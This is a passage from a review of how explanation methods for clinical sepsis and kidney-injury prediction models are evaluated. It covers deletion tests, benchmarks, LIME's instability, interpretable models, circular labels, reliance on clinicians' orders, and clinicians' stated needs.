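| Weight randomisation | Replace the trained weights with random numbers and explain again | An explanation that stays the same doesn't depend on what the model learned | Whether it describes the trained model correctly |
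| Known answer | Train a model on artificial data in which only certain cells determine the label | The explanation missed those cells, or the model found another route to the label | Whether the method works on hospital data |
| Repeated runs | Explain the same prediction several times | At least some of the explanations are wrong | Whether a consistent explanation is right |
| Agreement | Compare two methods on the same prediction | One method is wrong, or the two measure different things | Whether both make the same mistake |

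Agreement between methods is the weakest evidence of the five. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP-0 give identical scores for a network like the one in the Danish xAI-EWS, so their agreement there would follow from the mathematics and wouldn't show that the scores are right. Disagreement is at least a warning. For Google's AKI model, for example, the top-15 lists produced by gradients and occlusion shared only two features.

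### Deleting a measurement from a patient

Deletion comes closest to the definition of faithfulness. In its simplest form, it measures

Change in output = |f(x) − f(x with the K highest-scoring cells replaced)|

The replacement has to be a number, because most networks can't process an empty cell. Many researchers use zero, which after rescaling usually means the average patient's value. Suppose a patient's pulse was 97, 104 and 110 in the last three hours and the average pulse is 85. If the last reading is replaced with the average, the pulse falls by 19 beats per minute in an hour while breathing speeds up and blood pressure drops. The network may never have seen such a patient, and its output could jump for that reason alone.

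Repeating the previous value avoids this. A pulse of 97, 104 and 104 is believable, but as with occlusion, the network can still get much the same information from the neighbouring hours. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) used this replacement in *What went wrong and when?*, but they had already filled the gaps between laboratory tests by repeating the last result. If a network relies on a lactate result from three hours ago that was carried forward into the current cell, "deleting" that cell puts the same number back, so an explanation that correctly highlights the cell gets no credit.

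After the deletion, many researchers measure how far the model's accuracy falls. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) object in *TIMING* that accuracy depends on the true outcomes as well as on the model. If a model has learned a false association, deleting the measurement responsible can improve its accuracy, and an explanation that correctly identified that measurement would then score poorly. They recommend measuring the change in the model's output instead.

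### The right hour but the wrong variable

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) was the first large interpretability benchmark for time series. The team built 70 artificial datasets by combining ten layouts with seven random processes. Each record was a grid of 50 variables by 50 time steps. In most layouts, the team added 1 to a block of cells for one class and subtracted 1 from it for the other, so only this block carried information about the label.

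They trained recurrent networks, temporal convolutional networks and transformers, applied ten saliency methods and a random ranking, and reported results for the networks that classified more than 95% of records correctly. To delete a cell, they replaced its value with a new one drawn from the process that had generated it, so the altered records still looked like ordinary ones. This is possible only with artificial data. For real data, other researchers had proposed retraining the network after each deletion, but that tests a different network from the one being explained.

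Most methods found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every variable within them, whether or not it carried information. For a standard recurrent network, deleting the highlighted values reduced accuracy about as much as deleting values at random. The type of network mattered more than the choice of saliency method. The explanations that produced the steepest fall in accuracy when their highlighted values were deleted mostly had the lowest precision and recall, so a researcher who relied on the deletion test alone would often have picked a poor method.

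This could be a serious problem for the displays described earlier, because xAI-EWS and DeepAKI both rank variables and both use temporal convolutional networks, one of the types that Ismail's team tested. If the failure carries over, a doctor could trust the display about when something happened but not about which measurement was responsible. It may not carry over fully, because the artificial variables in those tests were independent, while a patient's pulse and breathing rate tend to rise together.

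The same saliency methods did well when Ismail and colleagues treated each record as a picture and trained an ordinary image network on the pictures, and when the records had a single variable. The team concluded that the problem comes from mixing time and variables, but couldn't identify the mathematical cause.

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores hours and variables separately. It blanks out one hour at a time and measures how much the whole saliency map changes. For the hours with the largest changes, it does the same for each variable, then multiplies the two scores. This raised the area under the precision-recall curve for plain gradients from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. A perfect map would score 1, so most of the gap remained, and each explanation required dozens of extra maps.

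### Two methods made for patient records

Tonekaboni and colleagues designed FIT (Feature Importance in Time) to explain why a risk score has just changed. It gives the measurement of variable i at hour t the score

I(t,i) = KL(new risk ‖ old risk) − KL(new risk ‖ risk knowing only x(t,i) from the new hour)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose a patient's risk of death rose from 10% to 40% in the last hour, which is a divergence of 0.31. If the new lactate alone would have raised the risk to 35%, 0.005 is left unexplained and lactate scores about 0.31. If the new temperature alone would have raised it to 12%, temperature scores 0.06.

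To calculate the risk from one new measurement, FIT needs values for all the others. It trains a second network to generate likely values from the patient's history, which avoids most combinations that no real patient could have. In a test where the correct explanations were known, FIT's explanations had an AUROC of 0.72 with this network and 0.53, close to chance, when the team repeated the previous values instead.

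Dynamask, from Crabbé and van der Schaar, gives every cell a mask value m between 0 and 1 and blends the measurement with its neighbours in time:

Altered value = m × x(t,i) + (1 − m) × average of x(i) over nearby hours

The method adjusts the mask until the prediction stays close to the original while only a chosen fraction of cells keep their own values. The cells that keep their values are the explanation. The others are blended with the average of nearby hours, so the altered record is believable because every value comes from the patient's own data. But if a patient's pulse stayed at 130 all day, that average is also 130. Blending then changes nothing, so the method can leave pulse unmarked even if the model's prediction depends on it.

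Both teams used artificial data in which a hidden state switches and determines which variable affects the label. Tonekaboni's team counted a variable as important only at the moment of a switch. By that standard, integrated gradients had an AUROC of 0.565 and FIT 0.798. Crabbé and van der Schaar argued that exactly one variable matters at every time step, and counted it at each one. Integrated gradients then scored 0.91 and Dynamask 0.93, while FIT and the remaining methods scored 0.85 or less. Integrated gradients and FIT changed places largely because the researchers had changed the definition of a correct answer. Each definition also suited that team's own method. FIT, for example, looks for changes.

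These comparisons also included the attention weights of RETAIN, which did poorly. In Tonekaboni's version they had an AUROC of 0.510. (The weights belong to RETAIN's own network, so the comparison with methods that explain another network isn't quite like for like.)

For hospital data, Tonekaboni and colleagues used 22,988 intensive-care admissions from Boston, with 48 hours of measurements each. One recurrent network predicted death in the next 48 hours, with an AUROC of 0.794. Another predicted whether the patient would need ventilation or drugs to raise blood pressure. The team selected patients whose risk had changed a lot or who were likely to need treatment, replaced the 50 highest-scoring cells for each one with earlier values, and measured how far the AUROC fell:

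| Method | Fall in AUROC, death | Fall in AUROC, treatments |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.133 | 0.050 |
| Occlusion | 0.095 | 0.058 |
| LIME | 0.087 | 0.064 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| GradSHAP | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.056 | 0.068 |
| RETAIN's attention | 0.032 | – |

DeepLIFT and GradSHAP are related to integrated gradients. FIT ranked first for predictions of death but near the bottom for predictions of treatments. The study design may also have contributed to its lead for death, because choosing patients with sharp changes in risk and replacing new values with old ones tests exactly what FIT measures. FIT did pass a weight-randomisation test, because its rankings resembled the originals less as the team scrambled more of the network.

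Crabbé and van der Schaar repeated the experiment with a similar network that predicted deaths from 31 variables. They replaced the highlighted cells with the patient's own average for each variable, and the predictions changed most when Dynamask had chosen the cells. This result is expected because Dynamask builds its masks using a similar replacement. Few predictions switched between death and survival with any method, which suggests that the replacements were mild.

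### Measurements that cancel out

In 2025, Jang and colleagues found a flaw in the usual deletion test that had affected comparisons for years. Suppose a high lactate raises a patient's predicted risk by 0.2 and a normal blood pressure lowers it by 0.2. An explanation that highlights both is correct, but deleting both at once leaves the predicted risk unchanged because their effects cancel out, so the test scores the explanation as worthless. A method that highlights several minor measurements that all raise the risk would score better.

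Their alternative, the cumulative prediction difference (CPD), deletes the cells one at a time, in order of importance, and adds up every movement:

CPD = Σₖ |F(x after k deletions) − F(x after k + 1 deletions)|

F holds the probabilities of both outcomes, death and survival, so the CPD is twice the total movement in the risk. In the example, the risk moves by 0.2 in each direction and the CPD is 0.8.

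Jang's team compared 14 methods on predictions of death in the Boston intensive-care data. The table below lists eight of them, with the year each appeared. Higher is better for CPD. Lower is better in the last column, because deleting the cells that a good explanation highlights should change more predictions.

| Method | CPD, 50 cells one at a time | Predictions unchanged after deleting 20% of cells at once |
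|---|---|---|
| LIME (2016) | 0.071 | 98.8% |
| Integrated gradients (2017) | 0.342 | 97.4% |
| FIT (2020) | 0.015 | 99.1% |
| Dynamask (2021) | 0.052 | 97.4% |
| Extrmask (2023) | 0.204 | 93.2% |
| ContraLSP (2024) | 0.013 | 92.1% |
| TimeX++ (2024) | 0.027 | 98.7% |
| TIMING (2025) | 0.366 | 97.5% |

FIT and Dynamask had each ranked first on intensive-care deaths in the articles that introduced them, but here they scored far below the older integrated gradients. ContraLSP ranked first of the 14 methods on the usual test but last on the new one. Jang and colleagues also showed that the usual test can easily mislead. When they ranked the cells by signed score, so that the top cells all pushed the prediction in the same direction, integrated gradients alone beat the newer methods in the table that they tested this way.

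TIMING is the team's own improvement on integrated gradients. The original method shrinks the whole record towards zero, which produces records unlike any patient's and keeps every measurement in the same proportion to the others. TIMING keeps random stretches of the record at their real values and shrinks only the rest. Its advantage on these data is small: a CPD of 0.366 against 0.342, each with a standard error of 0.021. Its scores no longer add up to the difference between the patient's risk and the baseline's, so a doctor can't read them as shares of the risk.

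The new measure has limits too. Deleting 50 cells one by one still creates unrealistic patient records, one at each step. When the team replaced deleted cells with average values instead of zeros, the CPD for integrated gradients fell from 0.342 to 0.172, so a large part of the score depends on the replacement. Jang and colleagues also warn that alternating cells that raise the risk with cells that lower it could inflate a method's CPD.

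Integrated gradients and closely related methods look like the safest choice for a developer today. Integrated gradients ranked second both in Crabbé and van der Schaar's version of the switching-state test and by CPD. GradSHAP, which is very similar to the expected gradients used in DeepAKI, had a CPD of 0.327. But neither integrated gradients nor GradSHAP reliably picked out the right variable in Ismail's benchmark.

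### When two tests contradict each other

Deletion tests and known-answer tests favoured different explanations on one of Jang's artificial datasets. Extrmask and ContraLSP were best at finding the cells that determined the label, but TIMING scored highest on CPD, the deletion test. Jang and colleagues take this to mean that Extrmask and ContraLSP described the data better than they described the model, since a network doesn't have to use every informative cell.

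Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) studied the contradiction in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* They generated series of 150 time steps, each with one pattern (a step, a pulse, a wave or a slope) hidden in noise. The two classes differed only in the pattern's strength or length. The team used gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion to explain the predictions of two kinds of network, and ran both tests on every explanation. The two tests' results correlated only weakly and often contradicted each other. Even with a single variable and an obvious pattern, an explanation could locate the pattern well but fail the deletion test, or locate it poorly and pass.

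In seven of the eight datasets, the explanations were also more accurate for the class with the stronger or longer pattern. An average over all patients can hide this difference. In the Danish data, fewer than 3% of admissions involved sepsis, so an average score for a sepsis model's explanations would mostly reflect patients without sepsis. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) makes the related criticism that an average can't show whether a method works moderately well for everyone or very well for most patients and not at all for the rest, and proposes plotting the whole distribution of results. A nurse responding to an alert needs the explanation for that patient to be right, so the share of failures would be more useful than the average.

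### Different explanations for the same prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the clearest example of an explanation that changes from one run to the next. It explains a prediction in four steps:

1. Generate many random variations of the patient's record.
2. Run the model on each one.
3. Give more weight to the variations that are closest to the real record.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few variables to the results and report its coefficients.

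A second run generates different variations, so it can select different variables. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) measured how often this happens with sepsis predictions. They used 15,309 patients from the Boston database, of whom 1,221 developed sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria. A recurrent network took 25 variables over 24 hours (600 cells) as input and reached an AUROC of about 0.75. They then explained the predictions for two patients 20 times each, with 1,000 variations per run.

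They compared the lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of cells on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five cells that share two score 2/8, or 0.25.

| Cells on the list | LIME, patient 1 | LIME, patient 2 | S-LIME, patient 1 | S-LIME, patient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top 5 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

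Two runs of LIME agreed on the most important cell only about a third of the time. A doctor who closed the explanation and opened it again would probably see a different main reason for the same alert. This may be partly because the temperatures at hours 23 and 24 affect the network almost equally, so which one LIME ranks higher is random.

S-LIME adds a statistical test each time LIME is about to select a variable. If a new sample might favor a different variable, the program generates more variations, up to 100,000, and starts again. This made the explanations almost perfectly repeatable. They listed recent temperatures and the latest blood pH and potassium for one patient, and mainly the latest pH values for the other.

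Two patients are a very small sample, and an explanation can be repeatable without being faithful. Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline gives the same scores every time, so it would pass this test even if all of them were wrong. Di Martino and Delmastro note that a linear model can't describe a network faithfully if the network's response is strongly curved even close to the patient, and that LIME's random variations may not resemble the patient at all. Generating more variations would solve neither problem. Zhou and colleagues doubt that a linear model with a few variables can suitably approximate a recurrent network, and they call applying such methods to time series an open problem.

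### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that hospitals and courts should use models that people can interpret instead of explaining black boxes. As Zhou and colleagues summarise her argument, a separate explanation may not be faithful to what the original model computes. An interpretable model avoids this problem because the model itself is the explanation.

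The explainable boosting machine is the best-known attempt to make such a model accurate. It learns a separate curve for each variable and adds up the results:

Log-odds of sepsis = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The log-odds is the unbounded number that earlier sections called the logit. The training program improves one curve at a time, in small steps, and cycles through the variables many times. If the constant b is −1.0 and an invented patient's procalcitonin (a marker of bacterial infection) adds 0.6, low blood oxygen 0.5 and age 0.3, the total is 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% risk. A chart of those contributions is faithful by construction because it shows the calculation itself.

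In *Accuracy is not enough*, Yagin, Aygun and colleagues (2025) compared five models for sepsis, using data on 1,572 patients with suspected sepsis at a Swedish emergency department, of whom 560 (36%) had it. On the original data, their explainable boosting machine had the lowest AUROC, 0.720, and LightGBM, a tree ensemble, had the highest, 0.772. They report the explainable boosting machine as the best of the five, with an AUROC of 0.848, based on results after they added synthetic sepsis patients to balance the data.

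The test set probably contained synthetic patients, although according to the article only the training data did. After balancing, the model's accuracy (0.787) is exactly the average of its sensitivity (0.809) and specificity (0.765), as it would be if half the test patients had sepsis. The same holds, to within rounding, for the other four models. Synthetic patients resemble the real ones they were made from and are easier to classify, so 0.848 is probably too high.

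The inputs are another problem, and the readable model makes it easy to see. Its chart of the most important variables has a positive blood culture at the top and also includes 28-day survival. Culture results take time to arrive, and no doctor in an emergency department knows whether the patient will be alive in four weeks, so this model couldn't work at a bedside. Reading such a chart correctly still takes care. When Yagin and colleagues discuss a patient whose sepsis the model missed, they first list procalcitonin among the variables that counted against the model's answer, then describe it as one of the strongest reasons for that answer.

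Cantaş Türkiş and Varol (2026) reanalysed the same patients in *Interpretable admission-stage machine learning for early Sepsis-3 identification in the emergency department*. They left out the blood culture and everything else that staff wouldn't know on arrival, added no synthetic patients, and tested the models on the 30% of patients they had set aside:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.767 |
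| Explainable boosting machine | 0.766 |
| XGBoost | 0.763 |
| Logistic regression | 0.753 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. A small difference could easily go undetected with a test set of about 470 patients, but these results show no sign that a readable model is less accurate.

These models used a single set of measurements taken on arrival, so they had no hourly trends to learn from. With hourly records, neural networks sometimes do slightly better than simpler models. DeepAKI and the attention model for cardiovascular deaths beat logistic regression by 0.04 or less in AUROC. For sepsis during a hospital stay, a fair comparison would give an explainable boosting machine summaries of each variable's trend and test it against a neural network on patients from another hospital. Mesinovic and colleagues want every developer to answer, among other questions, whether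 a simpler model would do as well.

A model also has to be small to be readable. Zhou and colleagues describe decision trees with hundreds of leaves and linear models with many variables as simple in principle but hard to follow in practice. Thirteen curves fit on a page, but the 152 features in DeepAKI would need one curve each, with kidney function split among several of them.

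## Plausibility: when an explanation agrees with medical knowledge

Faithfulness is the match between an explanation and the model, while plausibility is the match between an explanation and medical knowledge. An explanation can have one without the other:

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | An AKI model relies on falling urine output, and its explanation lists falling urine output | DeepAKI relies partly on whether staff recorded urine output that hour, and its saliency map shows this |
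| Unfaithful | An AKI model relies on which ward the patient is in, but its explanation lists rising creatinine | A sepsis model relies on lactate and fast breathing, but its explanation lists a vitamin supplement |

A doctor at the bedside can judge only whether an explanation is plausible, which determines its column in the table. Doctors have dismissed feature rankings as implausible, as the section on influence describes, but an odd ranking may accurately describe how an odd model works. The bottom-left case is the most dangerous because the explanation looks plausible, so doctors have no reason to check it.

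### Why a sensible explanation proves little

How much a plausible explanation should reassure a doctor depends on how often unsound models produce one too. Suppose that half of all models are sound, that sound models give plausible explanations 90% of the time, and that unsound ones do so 70% of the time. Then

P(sound, given a plausible explanation) = (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.56

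A plausible explanation raises the doctor's confidence in the model only from 50% to 56%, while an implausible one would lower it to 25% and so is much more informative. These rates are invented, but there are good reasons to expect that unsound models will often look sensible.

An explanation can look plausible even when it is wrong, partly because developers choose the inputs, often with doctors' help, as they did for the xAI-EWS. If doctors already consider the variables relevant, almost any ranking of them will look reasonable. Measurements also become abnormal together in very ill patients, so an explanation that picks the wrong abnormal value can still look plausible.

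Developers can even fix the direction of an effect in advance. In *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time*, Hourani, Jakubowska and Małyszko (2026) trained XGBoost on 51,833 intensive-care stays to predict, every six hours, whether AKI will begin in a 24-hour period that starts two hours later. The model reached an AUROC of 0.84 on later patients from Boston and 0.82 in seven hospitals in the north-eastern US. The team constrained the trees so that a higher blood urea nitrogen could never lower the predicted risk and a higher urine output could never raise it. This is a reasonable way to stop a model from learning implausible effects. However, the team cites the consistent direction of effects in the SHAP chart as support for the model's "physiologic reasoning". One of these effects is that low urine output raises the risk, a direction the constraint had already guaranteed.

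Many different rankings can also agree with medical knowledge. In the Boston patients, whose records date from the COVID-19 years, short-term swings in blood oxygen and a diagnosis of shock were among the top 20 features. In the north-eastern hospitals, breathing rate and intravenous diuretics appeared instead. Hourani and colleagues attribute the oxygen swings to the pandemic's respiratory illness, and suggest that shock added little in the other hospitals because blood pressure and urine output already captured it. They may be right, but if the two lists had been swapped, a kidney specialist could probably have explained that too.

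### When the label contains the answer

A label is circular if researchers define it using measurements or decisions that the model also receives as inputs. Explanations of a model trained on such a label look excellent, because doctors associate a disease with the inputs that define it.

The KDIGO urine criterion, which requires six hours of low output, shows how this works in Hourani's model. Suppose a patient's urine output fell below the threshold three hours before a prediction. If it stays there for another three hours, the patient meets the criterion, and AKI counts as beginning one hour into the prediction period. An explanation that highlights urine output is faithful and plausible here, but the model may have done little more than extend a six-hour count that was already half complete.

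Zhang, Xin and Guo (2026), in *A machine-learning-derived online prediction model based on inflammatory and nutritional composite indicators*, defend the use of creatinine as a predictor. Their random forest predicts AKI in patients who have both sepsis and multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. They excluded anyone who had AKI within 24 hours of admission, and the median onset was five days after admission. They argue that creatinine on arrival therefore measures how much kidney function a patient had in reserve.

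That answers the objection that the model detects AKI that has already happened, but creatinine is still linked to the label arithmetically. The team also used the first creatinine as the baseline for the label, and a rise of 26.5 µmol/l within 48 hours counts as AKI. For a patient who starts at 70 µmol/l, that is a rise of 38%. A quarter of the patients who developed AKI started at 239 µmol/l or above, where a rise of 11% is enough. High creatinine may therefore predict the label partly because a smaller percentage rise counts as AKI, regardless of the state of the kidneys.

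For sepsis, the circularity comes from defining onset by what staff do. *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score* sets the time of onset at the first order for a blood culture or an antibiotic. The model in *Machine Learning Models for Analysis of Vital Signs Dynamics* predicts onset four hours before the attending physician decides to start antibiotics. Both models therefore forecast what a doctor will do. If such a model also receives laboratory orders or drugs as inputs, it can succeed by detecting that the doctor is already concerned about the patient.

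Even the Sepsis-3 onset time may be later than the point at which clinicians would start treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset, so an alert four hours before onset would have reached them three hours after they wanted to treat. Clinicians probably think of sepsis sooner when reading a case description for a study than when working on a busy ward, so the true gap may be smaller.

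### Sepsis scores before and after doctors act

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much a sepsis model depended on staff already suspecting sepsis. They tested the first version of Epic's model, whose inputs include antibiotics, on 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs that someone had recognised sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

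The team took each patient's highest score and changed only the point at which it stopped counting:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Until the first order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Before anyone had acted, the model did no better than chance. Its AUROC was slightly below 0.5, possibly because patients without sepsis had more hours in which to reach a high score. Blood cultures mattered most. The AUROC was 0.53 when scores were counted only until the culture order, compared with 0.61 for fluids.

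Part of the drop occurs because less data is available early in a stay. To separate this effect from the model's reliance on staff behaviour, Kamran and colleagues built a simple regression from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If that fall of 0.09 reflects the shortage of early data, only about 0.06 of the 0.15 that Epic's model lost can be attributed to its reliance on staff behaviour. The first version of the model may have been copying the doctors, but it also predicted poorly before they had acted.

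An explanation that listed antibiotics would have been faithful to this model, and most doctors would have found it plausible, but it would have shown them only what they had just done. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found the same lack of warning in two county emergency departments, where the median alert came zero minutes before sepsis.

Epic's second version does much better on this test. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, its AUROC fell by at most 0.03, to 0.80–0.90, when the researchers counted only scores before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. However, staff were receiving the model's alerts, and an alert can prompt the culture and antibiotics that make a patient count as a sepsis case. The researchers found no rise in sepsis rates after the hospitals introduced the model, which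 makes it less likely that alerts added many cases this way.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* avoids that problem because the model ran silently, on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts. For Sepsis-3, stopping the evaluation at the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference, but stopping it at the first lactate order cut the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. The AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the restriction also changed the mix of patients. The fall in AUROC is therefore a warning that the model may depend on lactate orders, but it doesn't measure how much.

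### Importance is not cause

Hourani and colleagues found that a falling trend in mean arterial pressure contributed more to their AKI predictions than any other feature. They call this "actionable" because clinicians can respond with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Zhang and colleagues state that SHAP values should not be taken as evidence of causal effects or biological mechanisms.

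Zhang's team is right about the method. SHAP measures how the model's output changes with an input, and a falling blood pressure could earn the same SHAP value in very different situations:

- The low pressure starves the kidneys of blood. Raising it would protect them.
- An infection lowers the pressure and separately injures the kidneys through inflammation. Raising the pressure would improve the predicted risk more than the kidneys.
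- A sedative lowers the pressure in patients who were already ill enough to need a ventilator. The pressure is then mainly a sign of how ill they are.

Doctors have good reasons to correct a dangerously low blood pressure, but the SHAP chart adds nothing to those reasons. Hourani's model is also constrained so that a higher dose of vasopressors can never lower the predicted risk, and the article gives a spike in vasopressor dose as an example of what an explanation might show a nurse. Someone who read the chart causally would conclude that vasopressors should be given because the pressure is falling and withheld because they raise the risk of AKI. The contradiction disappears if both features are simply signs that the patient is seriously ill.

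Hourani and colleagues accept in their limitations that only a prospective study could confirm causality, for example by showing that acting on an alert prevents an injury. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the leading risk factors as modifiable and of the explanations as showing "likely causes". Zhang and colleagues are more careful with SHAP itself, but they too supply a biological mechanism for most of their eight predictors. A warning in one paragraph is evidently not enough to stop authors, let alone readers, from treating a ranking of predictors as an account of how disease develops.

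### Vital signs ahead of biomarkers

Two 2026 reviews mentioned earlier examined which variables rank highest in explanations of sepsis models, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether the rankings fit medical knowledge. In the review of 37 intensive-care studies, heart rate, temperature and breathing rate ranked highest, while the biomarkers C-reactive protein and procalcitonin rarely ranked near the top. The reviewers saw a gap between the models and clinical understanding. In the other review, of 43 studies, the most common top variables included breathing rate, consciousness, blood urea nitrogen, urine output and blood pressure. Its reviewers took their recurrence as a sign that the models agree with established risk factors. Whether such a list is plausible depends on whether a doctor expects signs of deterioration or signs of infection.

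The models are only part of the reason these biomarkers are missing from the explanations. Only a few of the 37 studies used C-reactive protein as an input and fewer still used procalcitonin, and an explanation can't highlight an input that the model never received. Some developers' choices exclude these tests. Hourani's team, for example, discarded every predictor that was missing more than half the time, which removes any test that doctors order only when they suspect an infection.

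The data explain more, because hospitals measure pulse every hour but procalcitonin only occasionally, so the records often miss its peak. Models can use procalcitonin when researchers have it, as the explainable boosting machine did in the Swiss emergency-department data. Zhang's team also recorded it, but their selection procedure left it out. That was probably correct, since all of those patients already had sepsis and procalcitonin was only slightly higher in those who later developed AKI (a median of 1.75 against 1.33).

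The expectation is also questionable. Johari and Chicco (2026) attribute the difficulty of early sepsis diagnosis to a lack of reliable molecular biomarkers, which would make it odd to fault a model for not finding one. An early warning also has to come from something that staff measure before they suspect anything. The vital-signs model that predicts antibiotic treatment used three routinely monitored measurements so that hospitals would not need laboratory tests. Adding procalcitonin might make the explanation look more medically plausible but reduce how early the model gives a warning, because an order for the test reveals that a doctor is already suspicious.

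### Explanations compared with nephrologists' diagnoses

Most studies judge plausibility by whether an explanation looks right to its developers. In *Interpretable machine learning-based individual analysis of acute kidney injury*, Sakuragi, Uchino and colleagues (2024) compared explanations with causes that kidney specialists had assigned independently. They studied 616 patients in Kyoto who were taking immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that can cause the immune system to attack healthy organs. AKI in these patients can come from the drugs, dehydration, infection, a blocked urinary tract or the cancer itself, and the treatment depends on the cause.

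Their tree model used 287 variables, with separate values for each of the previous four weeks, to predict AKI within seven days. Its AUROC was 0.880. For the 112 patients who developed AKI, the team calculated SHAP values over time and grouped those with similar patterns just before the injury. Three nephrologists reviewed the charts without seeing the model's results, and the team sorted their notes under six main causes.

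| Group | Patients | Most common cause | Patients with that cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Dehydration (low blood volume) | 9 (30%) |
| 2 | 13 | Drugs | 6 (46%) |
| 3 | 30 | Drugs | 10 (33%) |
| 4 | 39 | Wasting from cancer | 14 (36%) |

Sakuragi and colleagues conclude that the groups reflect the underlying causes of AKI in individual patients, but their data don't support this. In every group, the most common cause accounted for fewer than half of the patients, and none of the six causes differed significantly in frequency between the groups. Guessing the most common cause in each patient's group would have been right for 39 of the 112 patients (35%), compared with 30 (27%) for guessing "drugs" every time. Even this nine-patient advantage is probably inflated, because the best guess for each group was chosen after seeing the patients' actual causes.

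The causes were unevenly distributed among all 112 patients, from 30 drug-related cases to seven blockages, so chance would produce an uneven mix within a group. The team nevertheless presents it as a trend that some causes were significantly more common than others in groups 3 and 4.

The groups did differ in survival over the next 90 days, with group 4 doing worst. Its patients had high levels of two blood markers that rise with inflammation and tissue damage, and were eating poorly. When AKI began, 92% of them were in hospital, compared with 10% of group 1. SHAP therefore seems to have separated sicker patients from healthier ones, which is useful but isn't a diagnosis. The comparison is also limited because few patients had a kidney biopsy, so the causes the nephrologists assigned were informed opinions.

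Group 4 shows how easily a plausible pattern can mislead. The team describes the group as patients wasting away from advanced cancer, which fits the pattern of inflammation, poor appetite and diuretics. For 25 of the 39 patients, the nephrologists had named a different main cause.

### Who decides what a highlighted input means

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) object in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that an explanation leaves its most important step to the reader. If a chart highlights lactate, the doctor still has to decide what about the lactate mattered and whether it was reasonable for the model to rely on it. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will tend to choose the reading that fits and treat it as confirmation, even though the explanation hasn't tested the suspicion.

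Babic and colleagues made a similar argument about explanations that developers add to a black-box model afterwards. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they say these explanations produce "ersatz understanding", in which users believe they understand the model better when they don't.

Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous validation, inside and outside the hospital where a model was built, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. They also caution against requiring explainability before hospitals may use a model. The first version of Epic's sepsis model supports their view. Although the model was simple, researchers used the timing of rises in its scores to establish that it gave no useful warning.

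Many developers still disagree. Hourani and colleagues say that transparent reasoning in their model is essential for clinicians' trust, and Zhang and colleagues write that SHAP turns their random forest into a "clinically transparent" instrument. Neither claim resolves the objection, because clinicians may still have to guess what a highlighted input means. Zhang's team leaves the effect on clinicians' behaviour to future studies.

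DeepAKI provides a better answer, because its developers checked their reading of the saliency map by retraining the model without the recording flags. Developers can test what a highlighted input means, so the objection is weaker for them than for a nurse who has to respond to an alert within minutes. Validation doesn't solve the nurse's problem either, because it can't show whether the alert on the screen is false.

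## What clinicians say they want from an explanation

Several research teams have asked clinicians what would help them, through interviews, surveys and ratings of sample displays. The answers show what clinicians expect to find useful, which may differ from what they use on a busy shift.

Five studies are most relevant to sepsis. *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with staff at a children's hospital in Toronto about two imaginary tools. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with users of CONCERN, a live system at two US hospitals that predicts deterioration from nurses' records. Two teams built simulated records of patients with possible sepsis, one for *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*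 (2022), at the University of Pennsylvania, and one for *Clinician perspectives on how situational context and augmented intelligence design features* (2024). *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) combines a survey with interviews at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

| Study | Participants | What they responded to |
|---|---|---|
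| Tonekaboni and colleagues | 6 intensive-care and 4 emergency clinicians | A description of a cardiac-arrest alarm or a triage score |
| Schwartz and colleagues | 8 nurses, 9 prescribers | CONCERN, after one to six months of use |
| *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* | 6 nurses, 9 prescribers | Two invented cases and an imagined sepsis alert |
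| *Clinician perspectives on how situational context and augmented intelligence design features* | 12 clinicians | Simulated sepsis cases with a risk score |
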